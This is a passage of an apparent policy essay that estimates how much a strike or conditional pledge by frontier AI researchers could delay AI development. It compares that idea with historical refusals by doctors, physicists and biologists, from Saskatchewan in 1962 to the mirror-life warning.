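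Even with all this cover, a strike by capabilities staff would keep most of its pressure on a lab, because the next model would still be late. Monitoring staff have hardly any leverage left once they have covered all the essential work.

### A strike by safety staff alone

Abu Baker's claim that safety and alignment staff could slow capabilities work by striking alone is partly right. A model that ignores instructions or cheats at its tasks is hard to sell, and alignment researchers are often the people who fix these faults. A lab that has promised to test every model before release also needs its evaluators.

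A strike by a lab's safety staff would endanger people before it delayed the lab's work. If the lab could manage for eight weeks with the alignment methods and test results it already had, a four-week strike by all its safety staff would leave people less protected for a month without causing any delay. Managers might also drop the lab's promise to test, or release a model with faults that the strikers would have corrected.

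Safety staff have very different effects on the next model. Alignment researchers who make it usable and evaluators who would clear it for release could delay it by stopping work, with little risk to people who use the current models. A strike by monitors, security engineers and incident responders would cause almost no delay, because a lab can train a model without them, but it would create most of the danger. Abu Baker's claim is therefore a reason for some alignment researchers and evaluators to strike, but not for monitors, security engineers or incident responders to join them.

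Even during this smaller strike, managers could decide to release the new model without its usual tests. The evaluators would then have to choose between testing it, which would help the lab launch it, and letting the public use an unchecked model. They could avoid much of this problem by persuading enough of the engineers who train the models to strike too.

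## How much a stoppage would slow AI development

How many researchers would have to stop work depends on how much of a lab's progress would stop with them. If a fraction *f* of a lab's researchers stops work for *K* months, the lab loses roughly *K* × *f* × *s* months of progress, where *s* is the share of progress that depends on researchers and that nobody makes up, either during the stoppage or afterwards.

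If 40% of researchers stop for three months and *s* is one half, the lab loses 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured *s*.

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but few people know how to manage the largest training runs, and losing them would slow a lab more than losing the same number of other researchers. The lab also could not quickly make up for the loss by hiring. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that Anthropic could have matched its recent speed-up by hiring any number of people.

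The length and timing of a stoppage also affect *s*. Staff can catch up within a week of a one-day walkout, so *s* is close to zero. After a three-month stoppage, they never make up most of the lost work. Stopping just before a large training run could delay the whole project, whereas a run that has already started might finish without the strikers.

### How much progress depends on people

AI agents already do much of the labs' research. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing about three days' work for each day a researcher worked, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

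*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. OpenAI could therefore do without the people who check that a run is going smoothly more easily than without its inference engineers.

The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes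 other labs' models. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

None of this directly gives a value for *s*. When a researcher walks out, their agents might carry on working, or might soon stop because nobody is telling them what to do next.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, counting only the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If labour falls by 40% and computing power stays the same, progress falls by about 24%. The remaining researchers partly make up for the strikers because each of them can run more experiments. Dividing 24% by 40% gives an *s* of about 0.6.

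That calculation assumes that agents stop when the people directing them do. If agents need no direction and do three-quarters of the labour, losing 40% of the researchers removes only 10% of the labour, and *s* falls to about 0.14. At the other extreme, Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so faster coding cannot make up for a shortage of it. Losing 40% of the people who do that work would then reduce progress by 40%. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

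| Assumption | *s* | Loss if 40% stop for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Human work is a strict bottleneck | 1 | 36 days |
| Agents stop when strikers do | 0.6 | 22 days |
| Agents carry on without strikers | 0.14 | 5 days |
| AI does all the research | 0 | None |

Agents cannot yet work alone for long. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was also a small part of what agents did. An *s* of about one half therefore seems reasonable for late 2026.

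Tadepalli thinks that growth in experimental computing power, rather than AI labour, explains more than half of Anthropic's acceleration. By his formula, a lab that lost 40% of its labour to a strike could make up for it with about 87% more experimental computing power. No lab could buy that much in three months, though it might divert some from its customers.

The same formula implies that later recruits to a stoppage slow progress more than earlier ones. If AI agents stop working when the strikers do, the first tenth of researchers to leave reduces progress by about 6 percentage points, while the ninth tenth reduces it by 13, because by then so few people are left to use the computing power. Organisers who have persuaded 80% of a lab's researchers therefore still have good reason to keep recruiting.

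### The nearest lab that keeps working

A stoppage at one lab may not delay AI as a whole, and it cannot delay the frontier by more than that lab's lead over the nearest lab that keeps working. If the leading lab stops completely for a year and its closest rival is two months behind, the rival will reach each new level of capability at most two months after the leader would have.

When researchers at several labs stop work, each lab's total delay is its existing lag behind the leader plus the time it loses to the stoppage. The frontier is delayed by the smallest of these totals. Suppose 40% of the leading lab's researchers stop for three months and the lab loses 0.6 months. A rival that was already 0.3 months behind loses only 0.15 months, because only 10% of its researchers join. The rival's total of 0.45 months is smaller than the leader's 0.6, so the frontier is delayed by 0.45 months,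 or about two weeks.

Estimates of these gaps are rough. Dario Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In May 2026, a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge, estimated from public test scores that labs such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leaders.

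| Whose staff stop | Nearest developer still working | Most the frontier could lose |
|---|---|---|
| One leading American lab | Another leading American lab | A few months, or possibly only days |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Meta or xAI | 2–5 months |
| All American labs | A Chinese lab | 6–12 months |

A three-month stoppage by 40% of researchers would probably delay a lab by 5 to 36 days, so how far a rival is behind matters mainly when only one lab stops. Staff at the three leading labs could delay the frontier by a few weeks even if nobody at Meta, xAI or a Chinese company joined them. They would need staff at those companies to join for a complete stoppage lasting a year.

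The gaps could be smaller than they look, because labs keep some of their strongest models private. They could also widen during a stoppage, since some developers train their models on the leaders' outputs and would have nothing new to train on.

How much a stoppage delays dangerous AI depends on what drives progress. Suppose a lab loses 18 days of work at today's pace and later moves twice as fast because it has installed more chips. The lost work then takes nine days to make up, so dangerous AI arrives only nine days late. But if the lab speeds up because of its own better models, the stoppage delays those models too, and dangerous AI arrives the full 18 days late.

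### What Anthropic's delay is worth

The best recent evidence on deliberate delay comes from a decision by Anthropic's managers to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had already called for a slowdown in September, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

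*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the pause. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that the delay was only one of several costly steps the company was taking.

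The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate in December, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Staff can keep improving their methods and use the chips for other experiments, so the eventual training run should produce a better model than it would have in November.

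A partial strike would delay dangerous AI for longer than Anthropic's six-week pause. Under the illustrative formula, if 40% of a lab's researchers stopped work for three months, the delay would be six to nine times what the forecasters expect from that pause. Strikers would gain very little if they went back to work after only persuading a lab to postpone one pretraining run.

Waiting periods would slow AI development more. During a waiting period, a lab may not use a powerful new model for capabilities research, which limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Lifland's group expects that applying it throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, which the group expects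 would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

These estimates give a rough idea of what strikers could win. A manager who cared only about lost time would accept any demand that delayed work less than the strike would. A three-month stoppage that delayed work by 18 days might therefore win a 14-day waiting period, but probably not a 60-day one. The threat of further strikes and the risk of strikers leaving for good would increase the delay a manager would accept. A lab might accept 60 days more readily if its rivals had to do the same, because it would not fall behind them.

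This comparison also suggests that organisers should judge a strike largely by whether it helps to secure a long waiting period for the whole industry. The 18 days are useful to safety researchers and legislators, but the stoppage would do several times more good if it did so.

### Whether workers' power has peaked

Automation may increase AI researchers' leverage before it destroys it, although Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, argued in May 2026 that AI workers' power was near its peak and would vanish once AI could do all the research. Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have increased its researchers' effective labour by much more, perhaps tenfold. This is because better research methods are only one source of progress, and researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an increase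 of about twelvefold. A researcher who leaves now might remove the work of ten people, if their agents cannot continue without them.

This advantage disappears once agents can continue the work alone, which could happen soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. If Tadepalli is right that computing power explains much of the acceleration, full automation may take longer.

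Lovely's claim is therefore plausible, although researchers' leverage could still be several months from its peak. They shouldn't wait for it. As an invented example, if their leverage grew by 5% a month but each month there was a 10% chance that a new model made them dispensable, waiting a month would leave them with about 5% less leverage on average, so they should act as soon as they are ready.

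Workers' leverage also depends on what they demand. Lovely expects AI workers to have far more influence over a Pentagon contract than over the labs' drive to automate AI research, and the delay model supports this view. A lab might easily give up one contract to avoid losing 18 days, but it would gain nothing by promising to stop for a year to end a three-month strike.

Researchers can influence labs by turning down their job offers. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, because it supports his strategy of leading by example. But if he is right, labs compete so hard for talent that a few refusals can change their behaviour without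 delaying AI development. This influence will fade as labs need fewer people.

### A pledge that takes effect when enough people sign

Delaying AI development by a few weeks requires hundreds of people to stop work at about the same time. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes how a conditional pledge might achieve this. Researchers would pledge to stop capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab signed too. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

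Signatories could take a holiday, sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The pledge would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish the number of signatures from each company, using letters instead of company names, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the pledge took effect.

The trigger has two weaknesses. It requires *N* people at every lab, so the lab with the fewest willing staff can block everyone else. It also uses the same number for companies of very different sizes. With a trigger of 50, only 5% of the researchers at a lab with 1,000 would stop work for three months. With *s* at one half, the lab would lose about two days, roughly the delay the forecasters expect from Anthropic's postponed training run. A trigger of 40% at each of the three leading American labs would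 slow development far more, and the other four labs could not block it.

Verifying signatories makes it harder to keep their identities secret. The site has to check that they work at the labs, or pranksters could trigger the pledge and expose everyone who had signed it. The obvious check is to email signatories at work, but employers can monitor those accounts. The proposal's author sees no way to do this without risk. A lawyer could check payslips in person instead, but this would be slow. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, offers a partial model. It uses encryption to keep reports sealed until several people name the same attacker. Similar software could protect signatories' names, but somebody would still have to confirm where they worked.

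Signatories also change jobs or lose their nerve, so the site would need to let them withdraw. Others would stay on the list but not stop work. If organisers need 300 people to stop work and expect a quarter of signatories not to, they should set the trigger at 400 signatures.

The author argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. Signing it would be stronger evidence of concern than signing an open letter, and a lack of signatures would show that the public could not rely on researchers to restrain their industry. The second claim is doubtful, because politicians who saw only 40 signatures might conclude that few researchers were worried, when many had not signed because they feared a leak. The author wants to survey lab employees first, partly to find out whether enough of them would sign.

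### How one person can stop a strike

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) how two almost identical groups can behave in opposite ways. In his model, each person joins an action once a certain number of others, called that person's threshold, have joined. If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the one with a threshold of 0 stops work alone. The one with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

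If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one researcher would still stop work, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to stop. An outsider would see a mass stoppage at one lab and only one person stopping at the other, although the two groups differ by one step in one person's threshold. A small number of resignations is therefore weaker evidence of contentment at the labs than it seems.

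A simultaneous conditional pledge solves the problem. If all 100 promise to stop together, each can count on 99 others, which is enough even for the most cautious.

The pledge can still fail if one person refuses to sign. Suppose the researcher with a threshold of 50 will not take part. The most cautious researcher, who needs 99 others, now has only 98 and drops out. The next most cautious needs 98 others, now has only 97, and drops out too. This continues until only 50 people are left. Real groups would usually be less fragile, because several people would share each threshold, but organisers should still recruit more people than they need.

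A single trigger for everyone, as in the May proposal, would also work in Granovetter's second group. If the trigger were 50, the 50 researchers with thresholds below 50 could sign, stop work together and publish their names. The rest would then join one by one. A trigger of three would be enough in this group. Organisers of a real pledge would not know where the gaps in thresholds were, so they would want a trigger high enough to get past most of them but low enough to reach. They could estimate a suitable trigger through an anonymous survey asking staff how many colleagues would have to join before they would.

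### What it costs to take part

People's thresholds depend largely on what they could lose, and for many researchers the biggest potential loss is unvested shares. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and would forfeit another $2 million in shares if the lab dismissed them. Three months without pay costs them $250,000. If ten people strike and there is a 50% chance that the lab dismisses them, the researcher also stands to lose an average of $1 million in shares. If 500 people strike, the lab can hardly dismiss them all. If the chance of dismissal is then 2%, the average loss of shares is $40,000.

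These figures are invented, but they show why a pledge can make strikers harder to dismiss as well as more effective. The number of strikers is especially important because American law may not protect people who strike over a danger to the public. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the company could not realistically dismiss them.

A strike fund could replace lost salaries for a few weeks, but not millions of dollars in shares for hundreds of people. Organisers could schedule the stoppage just after many employees' shares vest. Labs can also offer people more money to stay. According to Obsolete, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google increased the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

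Immigrants face a different risk. About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, according to a tracker that the May proposal cites. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but some are on H-1B work visas. Striking does not by itself end their visa status, but if they are dismissed, they have 60 days to find a new sponsor, which would have to offer them a real job. If 30% of a lab's researchers held such visas and only 10% of them joined a strike, compared with 40% of their colleagues, the share on strike would be 31% instead of 40%. Before the stoppage begins, organisers could reduce the risk by finding universities and companies willing to hire dismissed strikers.

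The "research strikes" that Google DeepMind's organisers have considered would reduce the risks to participants by hiding who was taking part. Staff would keep making minor improvements so that managers would not notice the strike. This might work for a while, but managers cannot negotiate over a strike they don't know about. It would also lead managers to distrust what their researchers tell them, which is especially harmful at a company that depends on honest reports about dangerous models.

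Researchers at Chinese labs probably face the greatest risks. The May proposal warns that they could come under government scrutiny and suffer consequences well beyond losing their jobs, and that China has few precedents for this kind of collective action. Its author asks whether a pledge would be worthwhile without them. A pledge to stop work for three months would be, because even the highest estimate of the delay, 36 days, is much shorter than the likely American lead. Organisers could leave Alibaba and DeepSeek out of the trigger and still let their staff sign.

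## What doctors and scientists won by refusing

The proposal for a conditional pledge at AI labs draws on the example of biologists who gave up plans to build mirror life. So far, those biologists have got what they wanted. Other professionals who refused work on the public's behalf have had less success, and in at least one case the public was probably better off because they failed.

### Saskatchewan, 1962

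On 1 July 1962 the Canadian province of Saskatchewan introduced public insurance to cover doctors' bills for everyone. About 90% of the province's doctors stopped work in protest, according to Parks Canada's *The Saskatchewan Doctors' Strike of 1962 National Historic Event*, though they kept a limited emergency service going. They wanted the government to drop the scheme, which they expected to worsen care, raise costs and intrude on patients' privacy.

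The strike lasted 23 days. The doctors lost on their main demand and accepted a universal, compulsory plan. In return, the government guaranteed their control over treatment and let them choose how they were paid. In August it changed the law so that they could practise outside the plan, as The Canadian Encyclopedia records.

The doctors may not have needed a strike to win even this much. Badgley and Wolfe write in *Medical Care and Conflict in Saskatchewan* (1965) that the doctors had refused to meet the government for four months before the strike and had rejected several major concessions. Badgley and Wolfe plainly sided with the government, but the final agreement looks like something the two sides could have negotiated in the spring.

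The strikers were also easier to replace than they had expected. The province brought in doctors from Britain, and local citizens' groups opened clinics and hired doctors. Most of the province's newspapers supported the strike, but a rally outside the legislature on 11 July attracted only about 4,000 people, a tenth of what the organisers had hoped for, according to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan. By mid-July, some strikers were returning to work.

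The democratic objection to political strikes applies strongly here. The governing party had campaigned on medical insurance in 1960 and won 38 of 55 seats, even though doctors had spent tens of thousands of dollars trying to defeat it. Three years after the strike, Badgley and Wolfe found no sign that the doctors' fears had come true. The plan had the lowest administrative costs of any medical insurance plan in Canada, and patients could still choose their doctors, although nobody had properly studied the quality of care. Every province adopted the model within ten years, according to Osler Library's *Saskatchewan doctors' strike, 1962*.

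Many of the strikers were probably sincere. One described the "agony" of colleagues deciding whether to leave their patients and the province. But the profession made it hard for its members to find out that they were wrong. Doctors who supported the plan lost hospital privileges, and colleagues refused to consult with them. At an open convention, only a handful dared to vote against the majority. Organisers of a stoppage at an AI lab should worry if none of their colleagues will argue against it.

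### South Korea, 2024–25

South Korea's trainee doctors won much more when over 90% of them resigned together in February 2024. They wanted President Yoon Suk Yeol's government to drop its planned increase in medical school places, which had been capped at the same number since 2006, according to ABC News' *South Korea slows plan to hike medical school admissions*. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the walkout lasted 18 months.

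According to The Korea Times (2025), the doctors argued that South Korea's real problems were poor working conditions and the uneven distribution of doctors. Critics accused them of protecting their future incomes, Newsday reported. The government's case for training more doctors was at least plausible, because South Korea has among the fewest doctors per person of any developed economy.

The quotas reported in *Medical school admission quota rises to 3,548 for 2027 academic year* (The Korea Times, 2026) show how far the government retreated.

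| Academic year | Places | Change from the old cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,058 | None |
| 2025, as first planned | 5,058 | +2,000 |
| 2025, after the first concession | 4,567 | +1,509 |
| 2026 | 3,058 | None |
| 2027 | 3,548 | +490 |

The strike almost certainly caused the first concession, which the government made within weeks to persuade the doctors to return. The full reversal is harder to attribute. Parliament impeached Yoon in December 2024 after he briefly declared martial law, and he lost office the following April. The government abandoned the increase for 2026 that month. It had said it would do so only if the medical students who had also walked out came back by the end of March. Too few did, and Asia Business Daily reports criticism that the decision taught students that "just holding out" was enough. The trainee doctors returned in September, after a new president took office.

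The government has since partly undone the doctors' victory. In February 2026 it announced about 3,340 extra medical school places over the five years from 2027, according to Arab News' *South Korea will boost medical school admissions to tackle physician shortage* (2026). Yoon's plan would have added 10,000 over five years, so the doctors appear to have prevented about two-thirds of that increase. All the additional students will train through regional programmes, which partly meets the doctors' complaint about distribution.

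The Korean doctors' strike did serious harm. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Is a breakthrough finally in sight in Korea's longest ever doctors' strike?* (2025) reports that the authorities had processed 9,198 resignations by November 2024 and that 8,305 students had failed their year by the following May. Patients were harmed too, including those who waited longer for cancer surgery.

The Koreans did better than the Canadians mainly because hospitals could not replace them, and partly because they outlasted the president they were fighting. Neither advantage depended on whether the country needed more doctors. A successful strike shows how badly the other side needs the strikers, but it is almost no evidence that they are right.

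### Göttingen, 1957

In April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, publicly opposed the government's plan to arm the military with tactical nuclear weapons. Some had already tried privately to change the defence minister's mind. They lost hope when the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described such weapons as "especially harmless", according to the University of Göttingen.

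The scientists thought West Germany should voluntarily give up nuclear weapons of every kind. In the text reproduced in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they said none of them would help produce, test or use such weapons, but they wanted to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

This refusal had no end date, but it did not stop any work, because West Germany had no bomb project for the scientists to leave. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) recounts that Adenauer had renounced the development of nuclear weapons in the country in 1954, as a condition of joining NATO. In 1958, parliament voted to equip the army with nuclear weapons anyway, Time reported. The United States kept control of the warheads, and West Germany never built its own. The scientists' refusal might have made it harder for a later government to break Adenauer's promise, but it did not lead him to make it.

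They had more influence on public opinion. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that they forced the government to respond and gave later protest movements something to refer to. He attributes this partly to the signatories' prestige and partly to 1957 being an election year. He also finds that they acted out of political and strategic concerns about science as well as moral responsibility, and that signing mostly helped their reputations.

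Jacob Coxon gave up valuable shares when he left Anthropic, while the Göttingen scientists gave up nothing and still got the country's attention. Famous researchers may therefore be able to warn the public effectively without great personal sacrifice. Lesser-known researchers probably need to show in some other way that they mean it.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions against the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text preserved by the American Physical Society. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme.

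By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In October, the organisers counted signatures from nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading departments, according to a newspaper report quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

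The signatories withheld their endorsement more than their labour. David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, told Physics Today that every application for SDI money would look to Congress like scientific support for Reagan's plan, whatever disclaimers the applicant attached. The programme could manage without most of the signatories' labour. Simon Worden, an SDI official, replied that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed and that very little SDI research was basic science.

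Professors could give up SDI grants and keep their jobs, but staff at industrial and national laboratories had little control over who paid for their work. For them, a promise to refuse SDI money might have amounted to a promise to resign, so they circulated a letter to Congress instead. Of all the earlier cases, theirs is the closest to the position of researchers at a frontier AI lab.

Even the professors took some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told senators that he did not particularly want to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims. There was also pressure to refuse. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concerns about SDI but urged extreme caution in pressuring colleagues over their research.

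The United States never built the shield, but the pledge was probably not the reason. According to Slayton's *Discursive Choices*, SDI became a greatly expanded research programme instead of a working weapon. That research continued despite the boycott. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* describes a 1987 expert report for the American Physical Society that questioned several of the programme's fundamental assumptions about laser and particle-beam weapons. The end of the Cold War then removed much of the reason for the shield.

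In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. The survey was a better measure of physicists' opinion than the pledge because it included people who had reasons not to sign. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, so many physicists evidently opposed the shield without wanting to stop the science. A survey of AI researchers might similarly find that some who oppose superintelligence would not stop training models.

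### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, asked for a pause and got one. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg agreed to postpone the experiment.

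Other scientists soon showed that genes moved into bacteria could work there. In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter that asked researchers to suspend such work until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules.

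The rules worked partly because they offered researchers a safer way to do the same experiments. The more dangerous the experiment, the better sealed the laboratory had to be and the weaker the bacteria. For one category of experiments, researchers had to use strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which issued the rules in 1976, paid for the vast majority of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money.

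No law required the pause, so it clearly happened because the scientists asked for it. The rules came partly from outside pressure. The historian Luis Campos says participants at the meeting did not start drawing them up until lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

Scientists found it harder to hold back once there was money to be made. Yi (2025) records in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. One of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the commercial race to clone the insulin gene.

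Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. The pause was still reasonable, because nobody could be sure of that in 1974 and waiting several months did little harm. But the apparent lack of danger makes Asilomar a poor test of whether scientists can contain a technology that really is catastrophic.

### Mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

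In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended mirror bacteria to the US National Science Foundation as an exciting project, and the foundation awarded $4 million for research towards them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how many of them changed their minds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, became worried and asked the microbiologist David Relman to find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman couldn't, and neither could the specialists he consulted. A larger group then asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, was among those who became convinced of the danger.

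In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's summary. Several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

The scientists behind the warning now believe nobody is actively trying to build a mirror bacterium, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* says the scientists have already adopted a moratorium, but this overstates how formal their agreement is. Ireland found no sign of an official moratorium in February 2026.

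The warning very probably caused this change, since some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life. But the agreement has not yet faced a hard test. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the technology is still 10 to 30 years away, so scientists have given up a distant goal rather than a nearly finished product. John Glass, one of the 38, told Noema in *The Doomsday Organism* that he can imagine a drug company one day promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

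Researchers also disagree about how far to extend the ban. Adamala would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because she thinks having one would make a mirror cell fairly easy to build. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to make mirror ribosomes because they could produce useful drugs, and believes a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms in Texas, doubts the danger. He told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well.

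### What the two successes share

Only the biologists clearly stopped the work they feared. In both of their cases, those calling for a halt were largely the people who would have done the work, so they did not need concessions from an employer or a government. The table compares their situation with the SDI pledge and frontier labs.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | SDI | Frontier labs |
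|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people can do the work | Yes | Yes | No | No, except for the largest training runs |
| Stopping costs little money | Yes, at first | Yes, so far | Yes for professors, no for laboratory staff | No |
| Refusers agree on a clear line | Mostly | Yes for cells, no for ribosomes | Yes | No |
| Refusers have other work to do | Yes | Yes | Yes for professors | Yes |
| Funders support the refusal | Yes | Mostly | No | No |

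Two successes are very weak evidence for five conditions. If half of all refusals met a given condition, both successes would have a one in four chance of meeting it by coincidence. The cases are also not a random sample. Asilomar is famous largely because it worked, while a group of scientists who called for a pause and were ignored would have left little trace. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the accepted story of the meeting "near-mythic".

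The evidence about money is somewhat better, because the commercial stakes changed within a single case. Biologists kept to a voluntary pause while recombinant DNA was a research technique, but some broke much milder rules once they were racing to make insulin.

### Whether frontier labs meet these conditions

Money is therefore the most serious difference between the biologists and AI researchers. Frontier labs already sell the models their researchers would stop improving, and investors expect the labs to keep improving them. The NIH could support the biologists' rules by refusing to fund experiments that broke them. AI researchers have no comparable backer unless governments gain the power to license large training runs or restrict access to chips.

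The people who can manage the largest training runs work for competing companies in at least two countries, so they may find it hard to agree even though there are few of them. Most also need their managers' permission to change projects, whereas Berg could decide for himself to postpone an experiment in his own laboratory.

AI researchers also haven't agreed on which work to refuse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Many people can agree not to build superintelligence, as they can with a mirror cell, but it is harder to agree on which earlier steps to refuse, as with the ribosome. A model that writes better software is a useful product and may also be a step towards superintelligence, so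 researchers who all oppose superintelligence can disagree about whether to train the next model. A limit on the computing power used in a training run would be clearer, but it would also block some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need less.

Alternative work is the condition that frontier labs meet best, because capabilities researchers could move to safety work or build narrower tools. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP in remarks carried by SpaceDaily that many people want powerful AI for science and medicine. Researchers could make either move more easily than their companies, because most major developers are aiming for AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

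Researchers might do better to copy the biologists on a smaller scale, by refusing a dangerous technique before any product depends on it. One commenter on the May 2026 pledge proposal wanted signatories to work on ruling out opaque reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in a form people cannot read. Researchers could refuse to develop such models but keep improving ones that reason in readable text. The rule would be fairly clear, they would keep their jobs, and their labs would lose little as long as readable models performed about as well. If opaque models proved much better, the agreement would come under the same pressure as the recombinant DNA rules did during the race for insulin.

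## What tech workers won against military and state contracts

Tech workers who refuse work have mostly objected to what a customer would do with a technology, not to the technology itself. Of the eight actions compared in the table, those in 2018 achieved the most.

| Action | Demand | Tactic and numbers | Share of staff | Response | What happened to participants | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
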